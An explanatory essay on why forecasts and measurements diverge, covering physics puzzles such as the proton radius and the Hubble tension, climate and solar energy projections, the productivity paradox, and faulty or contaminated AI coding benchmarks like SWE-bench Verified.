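The proton radius puzzle closed without any change to theory. Before 2010, measurements on ordinary hydrogen gave a radius of 0.8758 ± 0.0077 femtometres. A femtometre is a millionth of a billionth of a metre. Physicists expected the same radius from muonic hydrogen, in which a muon replaces the electron. Under the Standard Model, the muon behaves differently from the electron only because it is about 200 times heavier.

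Miller (2026) explains in *The Proton Radius Puzzle* why a muon is a better probe of the proton's size than an electron. Because the proton has some width, it pulls slightly less strongly on a particle passing through it than a point would, and this shifts some of the atom's energy levels. The shift grows with the cube of the orbiting particle's mass, so it is about eight million times larger in muonic hydrogen than in ordinary hydrogen.

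A team at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland stopped muons in hydrogen gas, where about 1% of them formed atoms in an excited state that lasted roughly a millionth of a second. The team then fired a laser into the gas and watched for the X-rays that these atoms would emit if the laser's frequency was exactly right. They first tried frequencies that matched the accepted proton radius and saw no signal. After retuning the laser, they found a signal at a frequency that implied a radius of 0.84184 femtometres. This was 4% smaller than expected, a gap of 4.4 standard deviations. A more precise result in 2013 raised the gap to 7.2 standard deviations.

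As Miller recounts, physicists tended to look for the answer in their own specialities. Some proposed that terms were missing from quantum electrodynamics, the theory of light and charged particles used to relate the energy levels to the radius, but reviews of the calculations found nothing large enough to explain the gap. Nuclear physicists suggested that the muon distorted the proton. This effect should have been larger in muonic helium, and measurements on helium ruled it out. Particle physicists proposed new particles that acted differently on muons and electrons, but nobody has found any.

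The remaining possibility was that the measurements on ordinary hydrogen were wrong, or less certain than they appeared. In simplified form, the energy of the relevant levels in ordinary hydrogen is

E(n) ≈ −R/n² + L/n³, with L ≈ 8,172 + 1.56r² megahertz,

where n is the number of the level, R is the Rydberg constant (which sets the overall energy scale) and r is the radius in femtometres. Both R and r are unknown, so physicists have to measure at least two transitions between levels and solve for both. The two rival radii change L by only about 0.09 megahertz, or one part in 90,000. The accepted value averaged 15 measurements as if they were independent, although most of them relied on the same very precise transition. Miller thinks this made the stated uncertainty too small. Three older measurements that did not depend on the Rydberg constant gave 0.868 with an uncertainty of 0.022, only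 about 1.2 standard deviations from the muonic result.

Results from new experiments on ordinary hydrogen then moved towards the smaller radius, though not steadily. The last column compares each result with the 2013 muonic value of 0.84087.

| Year | Radius from ordinary hydrogen | Stated uncertainty | Difference from muonic value, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 0.8335 | 0.0095 | −0.8 |
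| 2018 | 0.877 | 0.013 | +2.8 |
| 2019 | 0.833 | 0.010 | −0.8 |
| 2020 | 0.8482 | 0.0038 | +1.9 |
| 2022 | 0.8584 | 0.0051 | +3.4 |
| 2026 | 0.8406 | 0.0015 | −0.2 |
| 2026 | 0.8433 | 0.0031 | +0.8 |

CODATA, the committee that recommends values for physical constants, still considered the puzzle unsolved in its 2022 review. Without the muonic data, its value was 0.8529, which was 2.8 standard deviations too high. Miller considers the puzzle solved since the 2026 experiments. The average of all seven results is 0.843, but about two-thirds of its weight comes from a single experiment. The seven results also disagree more than they should. If all the stated uncertainties were right, scatter this large would occur only about once in a thousand times. Some of these experiments probably still contain undiscovered errors, even if the average is now correct.

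A second disagreement remains among experiments that fire electrons at protons and measure how they scatter. In 2010 a team at Mainz in Germany obtained a large radius. In 2019 a team at Jefferson Lab in Virginia obtained 0.831 femtometres, which was 5.8% smaller and about three standard deviations away. Both teams had to extrapolate from their data to a collision in which the electron transfers no momentum, so the answer depends partly on the curve they fit. One reanalysis of the Mainz data gives the small radius. In March 2026 Jefferson Lab began an experiment that aims to reduce the uncertainty by a factor of 3.8.

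### The muon's magnetic moment

A muon behaves like a tiny magnet, slightly stronger than the simplest quantum theory predicts. The Standard Model predicts the size of this excess to better than one part in a million. Experiments at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York measured a larger excess, and by the end of the 2000s the gap between measurement and prediction was almost three standard deviations. In 2021 the first result from a new experiment at Fermilab, near Chicago, agreed with Brookhaven's. The combined measurement then exceeded the 2020 consensus prediction by 4.2 standard deviations, or about 251 hundred-billionths.

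The two experiments could have shared an error, since Fermilab had reused Brookhaven's storage ring. Many physicists hoped instead that unknown particles were affecting the muon. Because this gap and the proton radius puzzle both involved muons, some theorists tried to explain them with the same new particles, but the two gaps closed for unrelated reasons.

The third possibility was that theorists had miscalculated what the Standard Model implies. Almost all the doubt concerned one contribution, from quarks that briefly appear around the muon. It makes up about 0.006% of the total but is very hard to calculate. In 2020 theorists inferred it from measurements of how often colliding electrons and positrons produce particles made of quarks. A newer experiment in Russia, CMD-3, then produced results that conflicted with the earlier measurements. Its data contained 34 million events of the most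 important kind, about ten times as many as in most earlier experiments, and a panel of experts who questioned its team found no mistake.

Aliberti, Aoyama and colleagues (2025), in *The anomalous magnetic moment of the muon in the Standard Model*, concluded that the conflicting data could not give a meaningful average. They instead used results from lattice calculations, in which computers solve the theory of quarks directly on a grid of points in space and time. By then, more than a dozen new papers had made this method precise enough to use.

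The new prediction was 116,592,033, with an uncertainty of 62, and the final measured average was 116,592,071.5, with an uncertainty of 14.5. The difference is 38, within the combined uncertainty of 63. Since 2021 the prediction had risen by about 223, while the measured value had risen by about 10, away from the old prediction. The prediction's uncertainty also grew, from 43 to 62, but the gap would have closed without that increase, because a difference of 38 is less than one standard deviation even with the old uncertainty.

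A skeptic could object that theorists dropped the method that produced a gap and kept the one that didn't. Aliberti and colleagues published their prediction on 28 May 2025, six days before Fermilab announced its final result, and did not change it afterwards. This only partly answers the objection, because Fermilab's results from 2021 and 2023 were already public, so the test was not fully blind. The gap between the muon experiments and the theory has closed, but no one has explained why the electron–positron measurements that theorists once used as inputs disagree with each other. The prediction is also about four times less precise than the measurement, so a small effect from new particles could go unnoticed.

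### The Hubble tension

Some gaps remain after years of attempts to find a mistake. Astronomers can obtain the Hubble constant, the present expansion rate of the universe, in two ways. One way is to fit the standard model of cosmology to the cosmic microwave background, radiation left over from the early universe, and calculate the present rate from the fitted model. In 2018 the Planck satellite team used this method to obtain 67.4 kilometres per second per megaparsec, with an uncertainty of 0.5. (A megaparsec is about 3.3 million light years.) The other way is to measure the distances of galaxies and how fast they recede.

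The second method gives a higher figure of 73.50, with an uncertainty of 0.81, according to *The Local Distance Network* (2025), a consensus report by specialists in such measurements. This is 9% above the Planck value, a gap of 6.4 standard deviations. The distances might be wrong, since astronomers use nearby stars to calibrate measurements of more distant objects, and an error in the nearby distances carries through to the rest. The data on the early universe might also contain an error. Or the standard cosmological model might be missing something, such as an extra form of energy in the universe's first few hundred thousand years.

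The tension has lasted more than a decade. According to *The Local Distance Network*, researchers gave "relentless attention" to errors in local distances, with an unspoken expectation that finding one would resolve the tension. So far their work has made the local value more precise, but the value is still high. The 2025 figure combines several kinds of distance indicator and allows for the errors they share, so a fault in one kind affects the result less than it would in a single chain of measurements. This makes measurement error a less likely explanation for the gap than it was ten years ago. But it doesn't show which part of the cosmological model to change, and the gap was still open in late 2025.

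### Error bars that are too narrow

The sizes of these gaps in standard deviations all depend on the uncertainties researchers report. Henrion and Fischhoff (1986), in *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, compared historical measurements and recommended values of physical constants with later results. The reported uncertainties were consistently too small. They likened this to the overconfidence psychologists find when people judge their own uncertainty, because physicists must also judge how large an undetected error might be.

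*Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff, reprinted 2002) gives two examples. Robert Millikan measured the charge of the electron in 1912 by watching oil drops move through air. Fifteen years later his result turned out to be wrong by 0.6%, or three standard deviations, because he had used a faulty value for the viscosity of air. The second example is a quantity that describes a slight difference between the behaviour of matter and antimatter. Six measurements made before 1973 agreed reasonably well, but later, more accurate ones differed from their average by about seven standard deviations. Nobody had found the cause in the experimental procedures. The six results probably shared an error, so their agreement was weak evidence that they were right.

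Youden (1961), in *Systematic errors in physical constants*, had already pointed out such disagreements between laboratories. He noted that a laboratory often estimates its error by repeating a measurement under controlled conditions. Repetition shows how much the results vary within that laboratory but can't reveal a mistake that affects every repetition equally.

The largest of these studies, Bailey's *Not Normal* (2016), covers 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. Bailey divided the difference between every pair of measurements of the same quantity by their combined uncertainty. The table shows how often the pairs disagreed by more than a given number of standard deviations.

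| Difference greater than | Expected from a bell curve | Particle physics | Physical constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 41% | 42% |
| 2 | 4.6% | 16% | 22% |
| 3 | 0.27% | 7.5% | 14% |
| 5 | 0.00006% | 2.4% | 7.8% |

Small disagreements are only somewhat more common than they should be, while very large ones are thousands of times more common, so multiplying every uncertainty by the same factor would not solve the problem. A few results are badly wrong for reasons the researchers did not anticipate. Bailey gives the example of a particle accelerator near Geneva, where for years nobody considered trains as a possible source of error. Physicists then traced unexpected changes in the magnetic field to electric current leaking from a local railway line.

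By comparison, the AI forecasters in the AI Digest survey did well, since their intervals contained the benchmark results about as often as they should have. But five results from one year are too few to show how often forecasters will be wrong by a very large amount, and in physics, stated uncertainties are least reliable for errors that large.

About one pair in 13 in the data on physical constants differs by more than five standard deviations, so a gap of that size is not near-certain proof of a new effect. The Hubble tension, at 6.4 standard deviations, would not be among the largest 5% of those differences, which begin at 7.2. This comparison is a little unfair to the astronomers, who have searched for errors far more thoroughly than most of the researchers in Bailey's data. Still, the proton radius gap reached 7.2 standard deviations, and explaining it required no new physics.

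### What closed each gap

| What closed the gap | Case | Time open |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery of an unseen object | Uranus | about 25 years |
| New theory | Mercury | 56 years |
| New kind of measurement, which led to a revised theory | Solar neutrinos | 34 years |
| Better measurements of the same kind | Proton radius, in hydrogen | 16 years |
| New calculation from the same theory | Muon's magnetic moment | nearly 20 years |
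| Corrected input | Planet X | until after 1989 |
| Corrected input | Millikan's electron charge | 15 years |
| Nothing so far | Hubble tension | more than ten years |

New theories account for two of the seven closed gaps, but we can't use that proportion to estimate how often a new gap will overturn a theory. Most of these cases are famous because they were large, lasted a long time and had interesting endings. Textbooks have more reason to include Mercury's orbit than a small error in a planet's mass. Researchers also work hardest on gaps that might lead to a discovery, so duller ones can stay unexplained once everyone has adopted the newer value, as the shift after 1973 did.

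Bailey's data are a better guide to what usually happens, because he included quantities whether or not their disagreements had become well known. His particle-physics set covers 864 quantities, and 7.5% of the differences in it exceed three standard deviations. Very few of those disagreements can have led to a new theory, because the Standard Model has changed little since the 1970s.

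## What do persistent forecast errors in climate, energy and economics show?

In the physics cases, the quantity stayed the same while researchers improved their measurements and theories. The climate, the energy system and the economy change while researchers measure them, in ways that depend on investment, government policy and many people's choices. AI capability does too, since next year's best score depends partly on how many chips companies buy this year. Forecasts can also affect what they describe, because investors who read that solar power will stay expensive may put their money elsewhere.

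Long-running errors in these fields had different causes. Faulty corrections to satellite data hid warming in the lower atmosphere. Some climate projections were wrong largely because they were based on the wrong amounts of greenhouse gases. Projections of solar power were too low for two decades, and a change in policy explains only part of the shortfall. Economists still disagree about why computers did so little for measured productivity.

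### Satellites that showed too little warming

Between 1979 and 1995, thermometers at the Earth's surface showed warming of about 0.13 °C per decade, while satellites showed the air about 3.5 km up cooling by 0.05 °C per decade. The two trends describe different layers of air, so they need not match exactly, but a gap this large was hard to explain. Weather balloons also showed slight cooling, which seemed to support the satellite data.

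The satellites infer temperature from the microwaves that the atmosphere emits. Each reading covers a thick layer of air, so researchers combined two sets of readings to isolate the lower part. One set, N, came from looking almost straight down, and the other, L, from looking towards the edge of the scan, which picks up air from slightly higher:

T = 4N − 3L

Multiplying the readings by four and three also multiplies any errors in them. In 1998 two researchers in California found such an error. The satellites lose height because of drag from the thin upper atmosphere, by about 20 km in total over the 17-year record, and this changes the angle at which they view the Earth. The researchers calculated that the change had added 0.008 °C per decade of false warming to N and 0.052 °C to L. In the combined temperature, this becomes

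4 × 0.008 − 3 × 0.052 ≈ −0.12 °C per decade.

False warming in both sets of readings had thus produced false cooling in the result. Removing it changed the satellite trend from −0.05 to +0.07 °C per decade. The timing supported this explanation, because most of the false cooling had appeared in 1979–83 and 1989–92, when a more active Sun heated the upper atmosphere and the satellites lost height fastest. The correction was more than twice the stated uncertainty of 0.05 °C, so the error bars were again too narrow.

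The gap soon reopened. John Christy and Roy Spencer of the University of Alabama in Huntsville, who had produced the original record, argued for further corrections that largely cancelled the new one. One of these adjusted for the time of day at which satellites took their measurements. A satellite's orbit drifts, so it may pass over a place in the early afternoon at first and in the evening some years later. Because evenings are cooler, uncorrected drift looks like a cooling climate.

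Mears and Wentz (2005) derived a new correction for this drift in *The Effect of Diurnal Correction on Satellite-Derived Lower Tropospheric Temperature*. In the tropics, it had the opposite sign to the one then in use, and the corrected data showed the lower atmosphere there warming at a rate consistent with the surface. A Swiss Academy of Sciences summary, *Discrepancies between surface and lower troposphere temperature trends resolved*, gives the revised trends as 0.12 °C per decade for the Huntsville record and 0.19 to 0.24 °C for three others. It adds that the balloon data probably contained errors too. The agreement between balloons and satellites had therefore been weak evidence that either was right.

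Better measurement removed much of the original gap between climate models and satellite records, and what remains may come from faults in the models. Climate models predict that the air above the tropics warms faster than the surface, because rising moist air releases heat as its water vapour condenses. According to Skeptical Science, a website that explains climate research, two satellite groups find this faster warming and the Huntsville group does not. The Huntsville group corrects for drift by comparing satellites that were in orbit at the same time. The other two take the daily temperature cycle from a climate model, so their measurements depend partly on the kind of theory they are supposed to test. Mears and Wentz were still revising their correction in *A Satellite-Derived Lower-Tropospheric Atmospheric Temperature Dataset* (2017). The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC),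 which assesses climate research for governments, concluded in 2021 that models still overestimate how fast the air high above the tropics warms, partly because they overestimate how fast the tropical sea surface warms.

### Separating emissions from climate physics

A climate projection can be wrong because the model responds too strongly or weakly to greenhouse gases, or because people emit more or less than its authors assumed. Climate scientists can study the model's response, but emissions depend on economic growth, technology and politics. Hausfather, Drake and colleagues separated these two sources of error in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), which covers 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001.

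They first compared projected warming with observed warming, from each projection's publication until 2017 or its last year. Then they compared how much warming occurred per unit of forcing. Forcing is a change in the Earth's energy balance, measured in watts per square metre, that comes from outside the climate system, for example from added carbon dioxide. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds a forcing of about 3.7 watts per square metre, so the comparison uses

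warming per doubling = 3.7 × change in temperature ÷ change in forcing.

Suppose that a model projected 0.6 °C of warming from 1.2 watts per square metre of forcing, and the world warmed by 0.4 °C after 0.8 watts per square metre. The projection was 50% too high, but both ratios give 1.85 °C per doubling of CO2. The model was right about how much warming a given forcing causes, and the whole error came from the forcing used as input. Researchers can check this for a model from the 1970s without rerunning it, as long as the assumed forcing was published.

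Hausfather and colleagues counted a projection as matching observations if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two included zero. The results for the 17 projections fall into four groups.

| | Warming per unit of forcing matched | Warming per unit of forcing did not match |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature matched | 9 | 1 |
| Temperature did not match | 5 | 2 |

Ten projections matched the observed temperature, and 14 matched after the adjustment for forcing. Five projections that had missed on temperature now matched, while J. Murray Mitchell's 1970 projection no longer did. In several models of that period, the atmosphere adjusted to forcing at once, which ignored the heat that the oceans absorb and made the models too sensitive. They also left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made the forcing too low. These two errors partly cancelled, so Mitchell's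 temperature projection matched the observations.

The best-known miss is James Hansen's 1988 projection, which featured in testimony to the US Congress. His middle scenario, which he thought perhaps the most plausible, overestimated later warming by about 54%. Its forcing grew 27% too fast, mainly because Hansen expected more methane and halocarbons (a group of industrial gases). Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 leaves a factor of about 1.21, so the wrong forcing explains a little over half of the miss. Part of the rest arises because model trends use air temperature everywhere, while observations use water temperature over the oceans, which makes the model trends about 7% higher. After that adjustment, the model still warmed about 13% too much per unit of forcing. These are rough central estimates, and the uncertainties are wide enough that the last 13% could be chance.

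The results support climate physics, but the rise from 10 to 14 overstates how much the adjustment helped. Hausfather and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting no change. The average was 0.69 on both comparisons. Hansen's middle scenario improved from 0.48 to 0.79, but Mitchell's projection fell from 0.91 to 0.41. Estimates of past forcing are uncertain, which widens many of the intervals in the second comparison and makes a match easier. The method also fails when forcing changes abruptly or stops growing. Hansen's low scenario held forcing roughly constant after 2000, but the planet keeps warming while its oceans catch up, so the ratio comes out too high even if the physics is right.

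AI forecasters could run a similar check by dividing the gain in capability by the growth in compute. They would have to state how much compute they expected, as the climate modellers stated their forcings, and they would need a measure of capability as widely accepted as temperature.

### Two decades of low solar projections

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that advises governments on energy, describes possible futures in its yearly *World Energy Outlook*. The table shows solar power projections from the main scenario of several editions, which assumes current or announced policies. A gigawatt (GW) is roughly the capacity of a large nuclear reactor. The 2000 edition's figure comes from Energy Bulletin, the 2018 edition's from pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018), and the 2015 and 2024 editions' from *Solar surge will send coal power tumbling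 by 2030, IEA data reveals* (Evans and Viisainen, 2024).

| Edition | Projection | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 18 GW in total by 2020 | 1,185 GW in total by 2022 |
| 2015 | 1,405 GW in total by 2050 | 1,610 GW in total by 2023 |
| 2018 | Yearly installations fall to 90 GW by 2035 | 593 GW installed in 2024 |
| 2022 | 3,020 GW in total by 2030 | About 2,200 GW in total by 2024 |
| 2024 | More than 16,000 GW in total by 2050 | Not yet known |

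The world passed the 2015 edition's figure for 2050 about 27 years early. If installations stay at their 2024 level, the total will pass the 2022 edition's figure for 2030 during 2026. The projections for other renewables had a similar fault. pv magazine's *IEA talks energy transition but still low balls future growth* (2015) reports that the 2015 edition expected the world to install 144 GW of all renewables each year until 2040, barely more than the 130 GW installed in 2014. In 2023 the world installed 560 GW.

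Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* describes the pattern behind these numbers, which the Dutch researcher Auke Hoekstra had shown in a widely shared graph. Each IEA edition raised its starting point to match the latest data but still projected that yearly installations would stay roughly constant. If installations grow by 30% a year, they are 3.7 times as large after five years, so an edition that holds them constant is 73% too low for its fifth year. Every later edition is too low by the same share while that growth continues, however accurate its starting point. AI forecasters made a milder version of this mistake with company revenue in 2025, when an outdated starting figure explained only part of their error.

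The IEA denies that these were forecasting errors. According to its *World Energy Outlook 2020* (2020), none of its scenarios is a forecast, and the main one shows where existing and announced policies would lead. On the agency's account, solar power grew faster than projected because governments later adopted stronger policies, especially China after 2007. If so, the projections missed because of their policy assumptions, as Hansen's did because of his emissions assumptions.

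The defence is partly right, since nobody writing in 2000 could have been expected to predict China's solar programme. But the 2018 edition still projected a decline, more than a decade after China changed course. Policies can weaken as well as strengthen, so the defence does not explain why solar projections missed in the same direction for so long. The agency also made at least one mistake unrelated to future policy. Carbon Brief's *'Exceptional new normal'* recounts that, in the 2020 edition, the agency made a major change to the assumed cost of financing wind and solar projects, which considerably raised their expected growth.

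The IEA's use of scenarios is hard to blame for its underestimates, because commercial analysts who do publish forecasts also guessed too low. PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions* reports that in 2019 the research firm BloombergNEF expected 124 to 157 GW of solar installations in 2021, a range it later raised to 160 to 209 GW. Another firm, Wood Mackenzie, expected installations to level off at 120 to 125 GW a year through 2024.

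A review of IEA outlooks from 1993 to 2022 found that the agency's projections of total energy demand were largely accurate, even though demand depends on policy too. The review was written by researchers at LUT University in Finland, who favour an energy system run entirely on renewables and summarised their findings in pv magazine in 2025. Their university's own scenarios have erred the other way, by overestimating solar power. A 2017 scenario projected 3,513 GW of solar power in 2025. To reach that, the world would have had to install more than twice as much in 2025 as in 2024.

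Critics also accuse the IEA of slowing the growth it failed to predict. Hans-Josef Fell, president of the Energy Watch Group, a campaigning research network, told the German broadcaster DW that the IEA's scenarios made renewables look too expensive and discouraged governments from focusing on them. The IEA replied that such critics misunderstand the purpose of its outlook. If Fell is right, solar power would have grown even faster without the scenarios, and the gap between forecast and actual growth understates how wrong they were.

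### What a simple cost trend got right

Solar power spread largely because it became cheap, and forecasters underestimated that as well. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) examined 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020, made by nine teams that model energy and the economy together. The average projected fall was 2.6% a year, and every projection was below 6%. The actual fall was 15% a year. Over ten years, costs would drop to 77% of their starting level at the average projected rate and to 20% at the actual rate.

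A much simpler rule did better. Wright's law holds that a technology's cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total amount ever produced doubles:

cost = a × (total production)^(−b),

where a and b are numbers fitted to past data. Suppose that each doubling cuts the cost by 20%. Solar energy production has grown by about 44% a year for 30 years, which means a doubling every 1.9 years, so costs should fall by about 11% a year. That is close to the long-run rate of roughly 10% that Way and colleagues report. If production grew by only 20% a year, costs would fall by less than 6%. A forecaster who expects too few installations will therefore expect costs to fall too slowly, and high expected costs then seem to justify the low forecast of installations.

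Many of the elaborate models contain Wright's law too. In these models, cheaper solar power leads to more installations, which make it cheaper again, and without limits the growth soon becomes implausible. Modellers therefore added caps on how fast countries could build and floors below which costs could not fall. Actual costs have repeatedly fallen below those floors. Way and colleagues know of no evidence for such floors, and point out that these limits always push the results towards higher costs and fewer installations. In the terms used here, the floors were auxiliary assumptions, added to keep a sound theory from producing absurd results.

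Way and colleagues use a version of Wright's law that also estimates its own uncertainty. In earlier tests on about 50 technologies, researchers made roughly 6,000 forecasts from various past dates, up to 20 years ahead. They used only the data available at each date, except for the amounts that people later produced, which they supplied to the method. The errors were about as large as the method estimated. The tests therefore show that the rule reliably converts production into cost, but not that anyone could have predicted the production. Hausfather and colleagues tested the conversion of forcing into temperature in much the same way. Still, a plain Wright's law forecast published in 2010 came far closer to the 2020 cost of solar power than the elaborate models did.

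Forecasters who use trend rules also need a reason to expect a trend. Most technologies don't get steadily cheaper. Fossil fuel prices, adjusted for inflation, are close to what they were 140 years ago, and the cost of nuclear power has risen. Way and colleagues acknowledge that the energy models did better on such mature technologies. Even successful technologies usually follow an S-curve, in which fast growth eventually slows as the market fills up. Wagenvoort (2026) identifies biases in the standard ways of fitting these curves in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, a doctoral thesis on energy forecasts. A forecaster who extends exponential growth will be right for as long as it lasts, but it is hard to predict from past growth alone when it will end.

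### Computers and the productivity statistics

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Companies had spent heavily on computers and expected to produce more, but US productivity, or output per hour of work, grew by only about 1.5% a year from 1974 to 1994. Growth rose to 2.8% a year from 1995 to 2004, which seemed to resolve the puzzle. It fell to 1.3% a year from 2005 to 2015, while smartphones and online services were spreading.

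One explanation is that the gains are real but statisticians miss them. Search engines, maps and social media are free to users, so they add little to measured output. To test this idea, the University of Chicago economist Chad Syverson calculated how much output would have to be missing in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown* (2017). Losing 1.5 percentage points of growth a year for 11 years leaves output about a sixth lower than it would have been, a gap of roughly $3 trillion in the United States in 2015. Published estimates of the value people get from internet technologies fell far short of that, even though they tried to count the benefit of free services.

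Syverson made three other checks. Productivity growth had slowed in dozens of countries, and it had not slowed more in those that made or used more digital technology. If even a modest share of the missing output came from digital industries, those industries would have had to grow several times faster than the data showed. If workers were being paid to make things that companies gave away, national income should exceed measured spending on output. It did, but the gap appeared before the slowdown and came from high profits, not wages. Each check has weaknesses, but all three would have to be wrong in the same direction for mismeasurement to explain most of the slowdown.

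The other main explanation is delay. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners first had to redesign buildings and jobs around them. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Syverson argued in *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox* (2017) that AI was in a similar early phase. They judged delay the most important cause, but also considered that hopes for AI might be false, that statistics might miss the gains, and that a few firms might be gaining at others' expense.

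In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), Brynjolfsson and colleagues showed how delay can distort productivity statistics. Suppose a firm where 100 people make 100 units a year moves ten of them to redesigning its work around a new computer system, and output drops to 90. The statistics still count 100 people's hours but assign no value to the redesign, so measured productivity falls by 10%. When the ten go back to production and output reaches 115, measured productivity rises by 28%, although part of that gain comes from the earlier unrecorded work. They estimated that counting such investment in computer hardware and software would raise the 2017 level of US total factor productivity (output relative to both labour and capital) by 15.9%. Their argument therefore involves mismeasurement, but of investment inside firms, whereas Syverson's earlier tests mainly concerned unmeasured benefits to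 consumers.

Anyone who expected large gains can always explain a disappointing year by saying that the gains are still to come. The speed-up after 1995 fits this explanation, but the slowdown after 2004 is harder to reconcile with it. The explanation is more useful when it includes a claim that people can check now, such as whether firms are paying for training and reorganisation. If they are not, there is no hidden investment to produce gains later.

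For AI, national statistics are not yet enough to tell these explanations apart. The $100 billion in annualised revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic passed in July 2026 is only about a third of 1% of US output, and some of it comes from abroad. Even if customers gained twice what they paid, the effect would be smaller than the usual year-to-year changes in productivity growth. Trials that time individual workers, such as software developers, can detect a gain or a loss much sooner.

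## Can flawed tests create or hide a gap?

For years, an uncorrected error in the satellite record hid warming in the lower atmosphere. AI benchmarks also contain errors, which can make a system look more or less capable than it is. Correcting them can narrow the gap between forecast and observed capabilities, widen it, or reveal a gap where the forecast had seemed exact.

| Fault | What goes wrong | Reported score |
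|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer key | Correct answers get no credit | Too low |
| Tests that are too strict | Working solutions fail because they differ from the author's | Too low |
| Tests that are too weak | Incomplete solutions pass | Too high |
| Training on the test problems | The model remembers answers it would not have found | Too high |
| Weak elicitation | The model has too little time, text or effort to show its ability | Too low |
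| Different harness | Two tests of one model use different software | Either |
| Small sample | A few lucky or unlucky problems move the score | Either |

### The limit on SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 repairs to open-source Python software. A model receives the faulty program and a description of the fault, and writes a change to the code. The grader then runs tests the model has not seen, to check that the fault is gone and everything else still works. Programmers wrote these tests to check their own repairs, so a different repair that works equally well can fail them.

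In the AI Digest survey, the median forecast for the end of 2025 was 88%, and the result was 80.9%. Epoch AI doubted that faulty problems had held scores down, because earlier estimates put the share of faulty problems at only 5% to 10%, and 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one model in at least one run.

Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, explain where the estimate of 5% to 10% came from. They found 85 problems that none of the five best submissions on the public leaderboard had solved, checked 40 of them by hand, and judged 14 invalid. At that rate, about 6% of the whole benchmark would be both unsolved and invalid. They raised the estimate to 10% to allow for faults in problems that only one or two submissions had solved.

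OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the description left out, and the other seven had various faults. One set of tests, for example, required a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so a model that solved the problem with a differently named function would fail.

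If no model could pass these 82 problems, the highest possible score would be

(500 − 82) ÷ 500 = 83.6%.

The 88% forecast would then have been impossible to reach, and flaws in the test would account for at least 4.4 of the 7.1 points by which the forecast missed.

Later models exceeded this ceiling. Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% in April 2026. In a LessWrong discussion of the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, one commenter had thought the benchmark would clearly saturate well below 100% and had not been sure 93.9% was possible. Digital Applied (2026), an agency that compiled Anthropic's figures in June, lists 88.6% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 95% for Claude Fable 5. Mythos Preview's score corresponds to about 470 solved problems. OpenAI considered 82 problems flawed, so even if Mythos Preview solved all of the other 418, it must also have passed about 52 of those 82.

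### Guessing or remembering

A model can sometimes guess an unstated requirement from the conventions of the software it is repairing. It may also have seen the solution during training, because the software and its repairs are public. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company judged almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem description did not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the parameter's name and the approximate version of the software that introduced it.

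OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every problem. For some problems, all three reproduced the original repair or exact details of the description. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given little more than a problem's identification number. Because GPT-5 had access to the solutions, OpenAI used another model to check that it had not revealed too much in its questions. The results show that the models had seen some of the problems, but not how much this raised their scores.

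Anthropic's analysis suggests that memorization does not explain Mythos Preview's lead over earlier models. *SWE-bench*, an online summary of the analysis, reports that an AI auditor estimated the probability that each solution was memorized. If the auditor flagged any model's solution to a problem, Anthropic removed that problem from every model's score. Mythos Preview kept its lead however strict the filter was. But the auditor mainly looked for copied code and comments, so it could miss a solution that used only a memorized parameter name.

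A more direct check is to rewrite the questions. Anthropic did this for CharXiv, a test of reasoning about scientific charts, after finding most of its questions in the training data. According to *Benchmark Contamination*, models scored slightly higher on 100 rewritten questions than on the originals, so memorization probably hadn't helped them much. Anthropic could not easily write equivalent questions for another benchmark, MMMU-Pro, and it left that score out of its report.

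The 80.9% result is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many of the 82 flawed problems the best model of 2025 passed. The table shows what it would imply about the other 418 problems, depending on that number.

| Flawed problems passed | Score on the other 418 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 96.8% |
| 31, as many as GPT-5.2's "almost impossible" ones | 89.4% |
| 82 | 77.2% |

As a prediction for sound problems, the 88% forecast was nine points too low, almost exact or eleven points too high, depending on the row. The middle row is the most plausible, since GPT-5.2 was a leading model of the same period. If it is right, faulty tests caused most of the gap between forecast and result, unless memory also helped with the sound problems. Epoch AI was right that the faults did not cap scores near 80%, but it underestimated how common they were. Mythos Preview passed 88% a little over three months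 after the survey's deadline, so the forecasters may have been only a few months early.

### The replacement had faults too

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks. The best score on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of those tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation. An automatic filter had flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. A researcher working with AI agents judged 200 of them broken, and teams of five software engineers judged 249 to be.

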